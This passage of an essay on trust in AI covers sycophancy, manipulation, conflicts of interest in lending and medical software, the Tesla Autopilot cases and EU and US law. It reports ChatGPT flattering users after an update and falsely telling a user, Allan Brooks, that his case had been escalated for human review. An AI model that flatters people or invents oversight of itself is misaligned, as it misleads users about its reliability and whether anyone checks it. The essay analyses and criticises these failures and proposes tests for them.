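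The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because of good results with users, and later called this "the wrong call". The release began on a Thursday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the older version.

This account is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check much of it. It is still fairly credible, because it includes details the company might have preferred to leave out, such as the testers' doubts. Nobody there seems to have planned to flatter people, but on the indifference view of manipulation discussed earlier, flattery may be manipulative even if nobody planned it.

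OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The rule didn't help because nobody was measuring whether the model followed it. After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when users like the model. The second promise matters more because it lets the company act on a few testers' doubts against the preferences of many users.

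Another of OpenAI's promises is less convincing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier statement, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch flattery that people tire of, but not flattery that keeps them happy. The woman might never speak to her sister again and remain satisfied for years with the chatbot that told her she was right. Cheng and colleagues want developers to consider long-term social outcomes as well as satisfaction. These outcomes are harder to measure but closer to what she would want if she thought about it.

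### A complaint that nobody received

A chatbot can also gain trust by claiming that someone is supervising it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks, with Brooks's permission. According to Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. The episode took place in May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, so the withdrawal evidently hadn't solved the whole problem.

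When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT that somebody should report the matter to OpenAI. ChatGPT answered that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. Brooks was suspicious and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT replied that his distress had triggered an automatic alert and that it had also raised one manually. A few hours later, it told him that his case was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

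ChatGPT had invented all of this. It couldn't ask anyone at OpenAI to review a conversation, and it couldn't check whether an automatic system had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both limits to Adler by email.

Evidence that people are checking a system normally deserves some trust because it takes work to produce, but ChatGPT could invent an investigation with no effort. Brooks was right to be suspicious, but he could only ask the system he doubted, and its second answer was no more reliable than its first. He needed evidence that ChatGPT couldn't make up, such as an email from a member of staff.

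When Brooks did contact OpenAI's support team, its first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. In its next reply, the team explained in general terms that chatbots make mistakes and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. Adler sympathizes with the team over the volume of messages it receives. But Brooks had trusted both OpenAI and ChatGPT, and by then he had good reason to trust them less.

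One transcript can't show how often this happens. But the fault is unusually easy to test for, because OpenAI knows what its chatbot can do, including whether it can send a complaint, while it can't know for certain who was right in a user's family quarrel. Adler suggests giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

### Trusting the assistant and trusting its maker

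Brooks's case involved several kinds of trust, which Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) separate in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* They argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if the assistant is *competent*, meaning able to do what people expect of it, and *aligned*, meaning that it serves the user's values and interests. Both conditions apply to the developer too, since the developer has to build the assistant that way. The table applies their scheme to failures like those described above.

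| | Failure of competence | Failure of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant** | It says that ginger works better than chemotherapy. | It takes the user's side whatever she has done. |
| **The developer** | It has no test that would detect flattery. | It finds the flattery and keeps it because people come back. |

Manzini and colleagues give a plainer example of the last kind. A user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her. The assistant may be very good at booking holidays, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay the developer. All the authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which build such assistants, and they say directly that a developer's desire for profit may conflict with users' interests.

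The scheme helps explain why warmth is an unreliable cue. People who find an assistant friendly and familiar may come to feel that it shares their interests, and Manzini and colleagues note that they can form such bonds even when they know it is a machine. Warmth then seems to be evidence of alignment, but users can't tell from it who paid for a hotel recommendation. In Cheng and colleagues' results, agreement raised people's belief in the chatbot's abilities about as much as their belief in its integrity, which suggests that they don't keep the two kinds of trust separate.

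Manzini and colleagues want users to have evidence from the assistant's design, the practices of the company that makes it, and outside bodies that oversee both. At the design level, competence is fairly straightforward to test, since testers can compare answers about cancer with medical knowledge. Alignment seems harder to test when nobody knows the right answer, as in the quarrel between the sisters.

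But testers can detect sycophancy without knowing who was right. They could write a neutral description of a quarrel and ask the chatbot about it twice, once as each sister. Suppose they do this for 100 quarrels, only one sister can be right in each, and the chatbot sides with whoever is asking 80 per cent of the time. It then gives 160 endorsements in 200 conversations, of which at most 100 can be correct and at least 60 must be wrong. In real quarrels both sisters may be partly right, but a chatbot whose verdict depends on who is asking still isn't giving either of them an independent opinion.

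A developer could run this test before every release and publish the results. An outside auditor could repeat it, which would matter more to a user who has read about the update whose problems OpenAI's own tests missed. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require similar audits before companies release a model.

### What a colder chatbot would cost

A chatbot's warmth can benefit its users. Manzini and colleagues describe an AI tutor whose friendly manner makes young people more willing to work with it and improve their calculus. They think this is acceptable if it doesn't give the pupils false beliefs about what the tutor can do or whose interests it serves. A pupil who works through twenty exercises with a friendly tutor that explains eighteen correctly probably learns more than one who gives up after five with a cold tutor that never makes a mistake.

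A friendly manner may also help people say what is wrong. Someone with an embarrassing symptom will get useful advice only if she mentions it, and Cheng and colleagues cite research in which users disclosed more to AI than to other people. Manzini and colleagues warn that the same openness can harm her if the company keeps what she says and a criminal gets hold of it. That risk is a good reason to protect her data, and perhaps to remind her who can read the conversation, but it isn't obviously a reason to make her reluctant to describe the symptom.

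A plain interface also affects trust. If Liao and Sundar are right, it encourages people to see the chatbot as a mere machine and to discount what it tells them. Some people already discount chatbots' answers too much. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were far more likely to reject a correct answer. Distrust may also be more common among older people and among communities that earlier technologies have harmed. Manzini and colleagues point out that those groups could lose most by staying away if assistants become a route to health care or government benefits.

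The better aim is probably to keep a chatbot's warmth and remove its flattery. Cheng and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to think this is possible, because a warm tone alone did not make people more convinced they were right. Agreeing with people also raised their trust in the chatbot's integrity by less when its tone was warm. That result was only just statistically significant and needs repeating, but it suggests that a friendly chatbot might be able to disagree with people without losing much of their trust.

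A developer could test a warm manner as Yazan and colleagues did, by giving people true and false answers with and without warmth. If warmth made pupils persist and patients speak openly without making them believe more false answers, there would be little to object to. If it did, the developer would have to weigh that harm against the benefits. The balance would probably differ between a calculus tutor and an assistant that advises people about cancer.

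A warm and candid chatbot might tell the woman that the quarrel sounds painful and then ask how her sister would describe it. In the experiments, the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person at all. The woman might like the question less than being told she was right, and trust the chatbot slightly less for asking it, but she would be more likely to apologise if she owed her sister an apology.

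## Whose interests reliance serves when the stakes are high

The woman who asked a chatbot about her sister chose to use it, and she suffers much of the harm if it misled her. When a hospital or a bank relies on a system, more trust in it can benefit the people who sell or use it while harming the patients or loan applicants it affects.

At least five parties have a stake in how far doctors trust scan-reading software.

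| | Gains if doctors trust the software more | Risks if that trust is misplaced | Position when the software misses a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vendor (developer)** | Sales and renewals | Lawsuits and a bad name | Can say that a doctor made the diagnosis |
| **Hospital (deployer)** | More scans read per doctor | Compensation claims | Can blame the doctor or the vendor |
| **Doctor (professional user)** | Less work on each scan | Her reputation and perhaps her licence | Signed the report |
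| **Patient (affected person)** | A faster and perhaps better diagnosis | His health or his life | Has to find out about the mistake before he can complain |
| **Regulator** | Wider use of a technology it approved | Public anger | Has to explain why it approved the software |

None of them wants missed tumours, but they don't lose equally from one. The vendor may lose a customer, and the patient may die.

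Strange argues in *Beyond 'Our product is trusted!'* that patients can have rational grounds for distrust, and he criticizes debates about AI in health care that tend to assume patients and staff simply need persuading. In one European case, patients of a psychologist's clinic were blackmailed after their records leaked. During the pandemic, some migrants who had lived under authoritarian governments no longer felt able to contact their doctors once consultations moved online. Evidence that AI software reads scans accurately would not address either worry.

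Strange also doubts the usual safeguard of keeping a human "in the loop" as the final decision-maker. Doctors then take responsibility for outputs they can't explain, often without time to examine them. A doctor who has to read 100 scans in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. She may also lose the skill to judge when to step in. Strange borrows Reuben Binns's phrase "human-in-the-loophole" for a supervisor whose presence makes a system look safer but who can't really supervise it.

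A software vendor benefits when a doctor trusts its product enough to stop checking it, and benefits again if she is still formally responsible when something goes wrong. It is reasonable to hold her responsible if she has the time and information to disagree with the software, but otherwise she is mainly there to take the blame.

### One score and two decisions

A conflict of interest can remain even when a system estimates risk correctly. Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan to buy a van for her business. The bank will earn 1,000 if she repays and lose 10,000 if she defaults. She will gain 5,000 if the business succeeds and she repays, and lose 5,000 if she defaults.

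Someone who gains *G* from a repaid loan and loses *L* from a default should want the loan to go ahead as long as the chance of default is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

This is 1,000/11,000, or about 9.1 per cent, for the bank and 5,000/10,000, or 50 per cent, for the applicant. The table shows what each can expect on average at different levels of risk.

| Chance of default | Bank's average result | Applicant's average result |
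|---|---|---|
| 5% | +450 | +4,500 |
| 20% | −1,200 | +3,000 |
| 40% | −3,400 | +1,000 |
| 60% | −5,600 | −1,000 |

If a bank's software correctly gives a loan applicant a 20 per cent chance of default, the bank should refuse the loan even though she should want it. She could trust the score completely and still have no reason to think that the refusal is good for her, because the recommendation to refuse depends on whose gains and losses the software counts as well as on the predicted risk.

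The bank does nothing wrong merely by refusing to lend at a loss, but it would be wrong to tell her in a message that its AI had found the loan "wasn't right for you", because it would be presenting its own interest as advice. Calibrating her trust in the score wouldn't protect her from this.

An approval can be more dangerous than a refusal. Suppose the bank can seize and sell the van, so it loses only 500 if she defaults. It should now lend whenever the risk of default is below about 67 per cent. At a risk of 60 per cent, the bank gains 100 on average and she loses 1,000. She may well take the approval as a sign that experts think she can afford the loan, although the software has only calculated that the loan is worthwhile for the bank.

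### Systems that do their job

The philosophers Simion and Kelp would have trouble explaining what is wrong with trusting the bank's recommendation. They hold that something is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that an artefact's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from what its designers intended, and others come from history. People keep making knives, for example, because earlier knives cut things, which was useful to their owners.

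When a system's design and its history imply different functions, Simion and Kelp give priority to history. A cancer-detecting program designed to ignore common tumours would work as its designer planned. But people make such programs because they find tumours, so this one would fail at its function and be untrustworthy. This approach handles sabotage and bad design well.

But it doesn't help the loan applicant, just as it didn't help the insurer's customers who were likely to fall ill. The function of the bank's software, by design and by history, is to protect lenders from defaults, so it is working properly when it refuses her a loan.

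A critic of Simion and Kelp illustrates this objection with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see next on social media and video sites. Companies build these systems to increase sales or the time people spend on the site, and keep using them because they work. Some achieve this by encouraging compulsive use or leading people towards more extreme material. They fulfil their function very reliably, but the critic asks why anyone should trust a technology whose function is to exploit their trust.

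The critic's other example is a credit score that is less accurate for a small group. Suppose 950 of a bank's 1,000 applicants belong to a majority and 50 to a minority. One model is right about 92 per cent of the majority and 60 per cent of the minority, or 904 people in total. Another is right about 90 per cent of each group, or 900. A bank that cares only about total accuracy will choose the first model, which again does what its buyer wanted, even though it is wrong about two in five of the minority.

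Simion and Kelp could say that fairness is also part of a credit score's function. But if designers' intentions determine that function, fairness won't be part of it when the designers don't care about fairness. Suppose also that one recommender's makers want it to reduce political polarisation and it does so only slightly, while another's makers care only about viewing time. The second would, oddly, be more trustworthy, because it succeeds at its whole function while the first fails at part of its own.

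Fairness might instead be part of the function because people accept fair systems more readily, which helps those systems survive. But a system that merely convinced people it was fair would survive just as well. The critic points out that the ability to win trust would then count as a merit in a theory meant to explain when AI deserves trust.

Simion and Kelp have another possible answer, because they let the standard for trustworthiness vary with the speaker's practical interests. "The software is trustworthy" may then be true when the bank says it and false when the applicant does. However, on their account the applicant's interests only help to select which of the software's existing obligations matter, so they can't select an obligation to her if the software's functions don't create one.

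The critic proposes deriving a system's obligations from the role it plays among people and the norms that *should* govern that role. A program that takes over from a loan officer would inherit some of the officer's duties, such as treating similar applicants alike. Its duties would also depend on what the people around it can still do, so they can grow as people rely on it more. A diagnostic program needn't explain a diagnosis to patients if their doctor understands it well enough to do so. But if doctors have come to rely on the program so much that they no longer understand their patients' cases, the program has to explain the diagnosis itself.

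This seems closer to what people want from trustworthy AI, but it requires people to agree on what the norms should be. Human loan officers work for the bank too, and few people think they should lend at a loss. So the critic's proposal would probably allow the bank to refuse the loan but forbid it to disguise the refusal as advice. The applicant may get a clearer answer by asking what she is trusting the bank's software to do, and for whom. She can reasonably trust it to estimate her risk without trusting it to look after her interests.

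### A hospital, a doctor and a patient

People involved in a patient's care can disagree about how much the hospital should rely on software, even though they all want the patient to get better. That shared goal makes their interests seem more aligned than those in lending.

Suppose a careful second look at a scan costs a hospital £20 in a doctor's time. When the software has found nothing, a second look reveals a missed tumour in one scan out of a thousand. The hospital pays an average of £10,000 in compensation for each missed tumour, since most patients never learn that the tumour was visible on the scan. A thousand second looks would cost the hospital £20,000 and save it £10,000, so it saves money by trusting the software.

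Spending £20,000 to find a tumour that would otherwise be missed is probably worth it to the patients, and many would gladly pay £20 each for the second look. They want to rely on the software less than the hospital does, even if both agree on how often it is wrong.

The doctor has different reasons for relying on the software. If she dismisses a spot that it flagged and the spot turns out to be cancer, the record will show that she was warned. If she orders a biopsy and the spot is harmless, she can say she was following the software. She may therefore rely on its positive findings more than she should, and check its negative ones more carefully when she has time. This protects her from blame, but a patient who has an unnecessary biopsy may end up with a collapsed lung.

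| The software's finding | Hospital | Doctor | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing there** | Accept it, to save time | Check it, if there is time | Have someone check it |
| **Possible tumour** | Depends on who pays for the biopsy | Order the biopsy, to be safe from blame | Have a biopsy only if the risk of cancer justifies it |

The hospital is in the best position to secure its own interests, because it sets the doctor's workload. In the hospital system Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, each radiologist's number of scans nearly doubled after the software was introduced, while patient mortality did not change. That is a good result if patients had been waiting weeks for a scan, but otherwise most of the benefit may have gone to the hospital.

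The patient usually doesn't judge the software. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* (Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues) draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who argued that people trust institutions through the representatives they meet. A patient trusts the hospital because he trusts his doctor. If she tells him that his scan is clear, he will probably assume that she has looked at it. When the hospital decides that she needn't look, it still benefits from his trust in her, although he no longer gets the check he trusted her to make.

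Goisauf and colleagues, who based their article on a workshop with 14 academic experts, recommend involving everyone affected at every stage, from the first idea to use in hospitals. Patients could then at least object to a rule about second looks, but they would need to see the figures. A patient representative who hears only that the software is "highly accurate" cannot know that anyone is weighing £20 against his health.

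### Tesla and its drivers

Several American courts have been asked who is liable when drivers misplace their trust in Tesla's driver-assistance features. Tesla's cars came with features called "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", both of which needed an alert human driver. One could defend the name "Autopilot" by pointing out that aircraft with autopilots still need pilots, but it is hard to think of a similar defence for "Full Self-Driving".

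On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles an hour when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

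In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, the jury awarded $19.5 million in compensation to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million between them in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with both. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame.

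Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame. That driver was suing over a risk he had helped to create. Benavides and Angulo had not chosen Autopilot or read Tesla's warnings, and they could not have trusted the system too much.

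The two sides still disagree about what caused the crash. As Curley reported in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026), Angulo and the estate say the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot's defects contributed to the crash and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. Tesla says the cause was McGee's recklessness.

These explanations are compatible, because how reckless people are depends partly on what they believe. A driver who thinks only he is watching the road would have to be very foolish to hunt for a phone at 62 miles an hour, but one who thinks the car will brake for him may see it as a small risk. But people also reach for their phones in cars without driver assistance, so it is hard to be sure how much Autopilot's reputation mattered. Dividing the blame seems fairer than giving it all to either side.

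Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and was still asking it to throw out the verdict on 9 November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

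California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pursued Tesla over its advertising rather than over a crash. The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) says that from May 2021 Tesla's marketing used the two names and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". McGee crashed two years earlier, so these advertisements can't have influenced him. An administrative law judge decided that the names were misleading and broke state law, and the DMV agreed in December 2025. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports that the ruling placed Tesla's names in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

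The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. The DMV gave the company 60 days to stop using "Autopilot" and avoid the suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in the state.

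Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026) quotes Tesla's argument that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements that they do not make the vehicle autonomous". Tech Times' *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions* (2026) reports that Tesla calls the order unconstitutional and says the regulators never showed that the names misled anyone.

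Tesla's argument has some force, because a driver who had read those statements would have had little excuse for believing that his car could drive itself. But a buyer who had also read the advertisement had to decide which to believe, and the product's name supported the advertisement. The name could help Tesla sell the car to people who hoped it would drive itself, and the warnings could help Tesla show that a crash was the driver's fault. If Tesla chose the names for their ambiguity, as stated in the ruling, then despite the warnings this was manipulation on the trickery account.

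Buyers who felt cheated have had less success. In October 2026, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, stopped California customers from suing Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims. Chiem reports in *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* (2026) that the court found no proof that the customers had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware. They have asked the full court to reconsider.

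The court's reason concerned who saw the statement, not whether it was true. Six months earlier, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had acknowledged that millions of its cars lacked the equipment to drive without human supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026). Many of their owners had paid thousands of dollars for that ability. Customers who have lost a few thousand dollars will rarely sue on their own, because legal fees could exceed what they would win.

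### Trust as a commodity

People in business often talk about "building", "winning" or "gaining" trust. Pink, Quilty and colleagues, in *Trust, Artificial Intelligence and Software Practitioners*, cite research suggesting that industry often treats trust as a commodity or resource. They object that trust is not a fixed thing that anyone can acquire, but something closer to a feeling about what will happen next, which arises in a particular situation and changes with it. Strange similarly criticises developers who announce that their product is "trusted", because he thinks people have to keep renegotiating trust as the technology and their needs change.

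A doctor trusts a vendor's program to find spots on a lung because she has seen it do so for two years. The vendor then uses its reputation to sell her hospital a second program, which recommends patients for early discharge. If the vendor thinks of her trust as a resource, it will see no reason not to use it to sell the new product. But she trusted the company with finding spots, and her experience with the first program is hardly any evidence about the second.

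Talking about trust as a commodity also makes it easy to forget whose trust it is. A vendor might advertise that nine in ten doctors trust its software, and a hospital might buy it partly for that reason. That figure doesn't include the patients, who have the most to lose. Strange thinks part of the problem is that many developers see public involvement in design as an obstacle to innovation, though his evidence for this is only anecdotal.

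The criticism can go too far, because profiting from trust gives companies more reason to deserve it. A shopkeeper who values his good name as an asset, for example, has a reason not to sell bad food. Whether the profit motive protects people depends on what a company would lose by letting them down.

### When self-interest protects other people

A company that harms people can lose customers, its reputation or lawsuits. Defenders of the market can say that these risks make conflicts like the bank's or Tesla's smaller than they look. Each risk can bring a company's interests closer to other people's, but only under certain conditions.

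Reputation gives a vendor a financial reason to fix a fault only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a fault in a vendor's scan software would cost £3 million to fix, and the vendor would lose £10 million in future profits if the fault became public. A vendor that cares only about money will fix the fault if the chance of exposure is above 30 per cent, and otherwise hide it. Exposure is much less likely when software misses a tumour than when a car hits a parked SUV in front of witnesses, because patients die of cancer even in well-run hospitals. A company that expects to close or be sold next year also has little reason to protect its reputation.

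Competition could help the woman who wants a van. At a 20 per cent risk of default, the loan costs the bank 1,200 on average and gains her 3,000, so together they would be 1,800 better off if it went ahead. If she paid an extra 1,500 whenever she repaid the loan, the bank would break even and she would still be 1,800 better off on average, assuming the higher price didn't make her more likely to default. A bank with no rivals could charge her up to 3,750 extra and keep nearly all the benefit. If several banks wanted her business and she could compare their offers, the extra charge should fall towards 1,500.

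But above a risk of about 29 per cent, no price would leave both her and the bank better off. Competition also works only for people who can go elsewhere. The applicant may be able to try another bank, but a patient in an ambulance can't compare hospitals' software. Benavides and Angulo weren't Tesla's customers, so Tesla could not have lost their business. Competition might even have made things worse for them if drivers preferred the car with the more exciting name.

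Liability is the main protection for people like them. In the hospital example, the hospital gains from second looks once it expects to pay more than £20,000 per missed tumour. The patient then gets the second look he wants, whether or not anyone at the hospital cares about him. Goisauf and colleagues describe a dispute among legal scholars over whether law replaces trust in such cases or helps people feel safe enough to trust. The law may do both for the patient, since he no longer needs to believe in the hospital's goodwill and has better evidence that it will behave well.

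The Florida verdict seems to have made Tesla take the risk of losing in court more seriously. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that the company had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial. Jalopnik, also citing Electrek, says that Tesla has since settled at least four other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes. These settlements don't show that its cars or its drivers have become safer. In California, the threat of a 30-day sales ban got the company to drop a name.

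Kang reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026) that business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the appeals court that the verdict could hold back innovative products. Their concern is reasonable if a product does more good than harm. For example, a driver-assistance system might prevent ten deaths a year and cause two because some drivers rely on it too much. If its maker had to pay for the two deaths and gained nothing from preventing the ten, it might withdraw the system, and eight more people would die each year.

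But the maker gains from preventing deaths, because people pay more for safer cars. It may also be able to prevent at least one of the other two deaths cheaply. A plainer name costs almost nothing and might keep a few drivers watching the road. Liability does the most good where a company can reduce a danger cheaply but would otherwise have no reason to.

A lawsuit does much less good when the injured person can't tell what happened. Everyone could see that a Tesla had hit Benavides and Angulo, and the court could then examine why. A patient whose cancer is found a year late doesn't know whether his earlier scan showed anything, whether software read it, or whether his doctor looked at it, and only the hospital has the records that would tell him.

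## What the law forbids

A patient can't sue over a missed tumour he never hears about, but legislators can ban some designs before they hurt anyone or make companies build in safeguards. The European Union directly bans manipulative AI. The United States relies mainly on an older law against deceiving consumers, and several states have added rules for chatbots.

### The European ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system that manipulates people with seriously harmful results. To apply the ban, a regulator has to show that the system used a certain kind of technique, that this impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm followed or was reasonably likely to.

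The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain each condition. They are the best guide so far, but the Commission said in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The technique can be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. A subliminal technique works below conscious awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative one undermines people's free choice, typically by exploiting a bias or weakness. A deceptive one presents false or misleading information. The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pushed to add the other two, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under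 the EU AI Act*.

The European Commission reads the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques as covering some manipulation that nobody at the company intended. For example, a chatbot may learn such techniques from its training data or from people's ratings of its answers. The ban can also apply when users know about the influence but can't resist it. The law therefore covers cases that wouldn't count as manipulation if manipulation had to be hidden and intended. But a company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company took appropriate precautions against serious harm.

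The second condition requires a substantial loss of the ability to decide, not just a minor influence. According to the guidelines, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might be affecting them to make an informed decision. Regulators normally consider an average member of the group the system targets. If the system tailors its messages to one person's weaknesses, regulators can consider that person instead.

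Third, the technique must lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A warm voice that reassures a doctor about a biopsy she was already going to order hasn't changed her decision. The regulator doesn't have to wait until people have acted, because a likely effect is enough.

The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. It may also fall on someone other than the user, so the ban can protect a patient whose doctor was manipulated. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the company could have foreseen the harm. A bruise usually wouldn't count, but a serious injury would.

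A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites these penalties as one reason to interpret the bans narrowly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities oversee most other systems, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them.

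### What counts as lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a persuader is open about the influence, gives accurate information and leaves people able to evaluate it. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason. A shop's chatbot may recommend products if customers can see and control how it recommends them. A system manipulates customers if it secretly infers their moods and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

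A large effect on people's behaviour isn't enough to make an influence unlawful. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (2026), an article from the American law firm Jones Walker, reports that shoppers at the department store Macy's who used its chatbot spent 400 per cent more than other shoppers. Many of them may already have wanted to buy something. Even if the chatbot caused some of the extra spending, a European regulator would have to ask how it did so and whether it seriously harmed anyone.

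Consent can also matter. The Commission imagines an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language, and considers the app acceptable if users know how it works and freely agree to use it. This resembles the earlier case of a smoker who chooses an app because it will influence him.

The guidelines are less helpful about a warm voice. An openly friendly assistant that gives accurate information looks like persuasion. Choosing the voice because it stops doctors from questioning bad readings looks more like manipulation. Under the guidelines, a system that complies with other laws is more likely to be lawful here too, but data protection and consumer law don't specify how warm software may sound when it speaks to a doctor.

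### Duties to counter overreliance

The Act also addresses overreliance that doesn't involve manipulation. Article 14 requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them properly. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on that output automatically.

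This is close to what advocates of calibrated trust want, since it treats too much trust as a design fault. But a doctor with less than five minutes for each scan could understand automation bias and still have no time to resist it. Article 26 helps a little, because it requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which arguably includes time.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the duties the amendment postponed.

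| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems | Credit scoring, recruitment, law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponed requirements therefore apply to the bank's credit score from December 2027 and to the scan-reading software, if it is a medical device, from August 2028. The amendment didn't postpone the ban on manipulation, so European law forbids the worst cases of misplaced trust but doesn't yet require the ordinary precautions against it.

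Those precautions also depend on whoever checks them. Bareis observes in *The trustification of AI* that the Act aims to promote the uptake of "trustworthy" AI but never defines trust. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, and the provider sometimes carries out that assessment itself. In that case, a doctor who trusts the software because it passed is partly trusting the provider's own account of it.

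### Deception in American law

American law has no general ban on manipulative AI, but Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. In a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined deception as a claim, omission or other practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect their choices.

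The test for deception requires neither intent nor proof of serious harm. If a vendor falsely says that its software is right 94 per cent of the time, the claim is deceptive because buyers would care about the difference in accuracy.

The FTC has mostly applied this test to false claims about what AI can do. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot performed as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. That year the FTC also accused Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, of making misleading claims about how well the scanners could detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was 53 per cent accurate on general text.

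These cases were easy in one respect, because each company had made a testable claim. Jones Walker suggests that Section 5 may also cover chatbots whose design misleads users or leaves out important facts about their limits or incentives. On that reading, a travel assistant that hides the commission it earns from hotels could be deceptive. It would be harder to show that a warm or soothing tone alone misleads a reasonable person, because tone contains no specific claim.

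### State laws on companion chatbots

Some states have started to regulate directly how chatbots interact with people. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to *AI companion chatbots*, which it defines as systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition is broad enough to include many chatbots not sold as companions, but it excludes certain bots for customer service, video games and schools.

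The operator must tell every user that the chatbot isn't human, at the start and at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming otherwise. The operator must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm.

The rules on "manipulative engagement techniques" protect only minors. They apply if the operator knows that a user is under 18 or the chatbot is aimed at minors, and they require reasonable measures against techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship. These techniques include excessive praise meant to create attachment, imitating a romance, encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents, and guilt-tripping a user who wants to leave by pretending to be lonely or hurt.

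Unlike the European ban, the Washington law doesn't require proof that a listed technique did serious harm. But it gives operators a reason not to find out how old their users are, unless the product is obviously for children.

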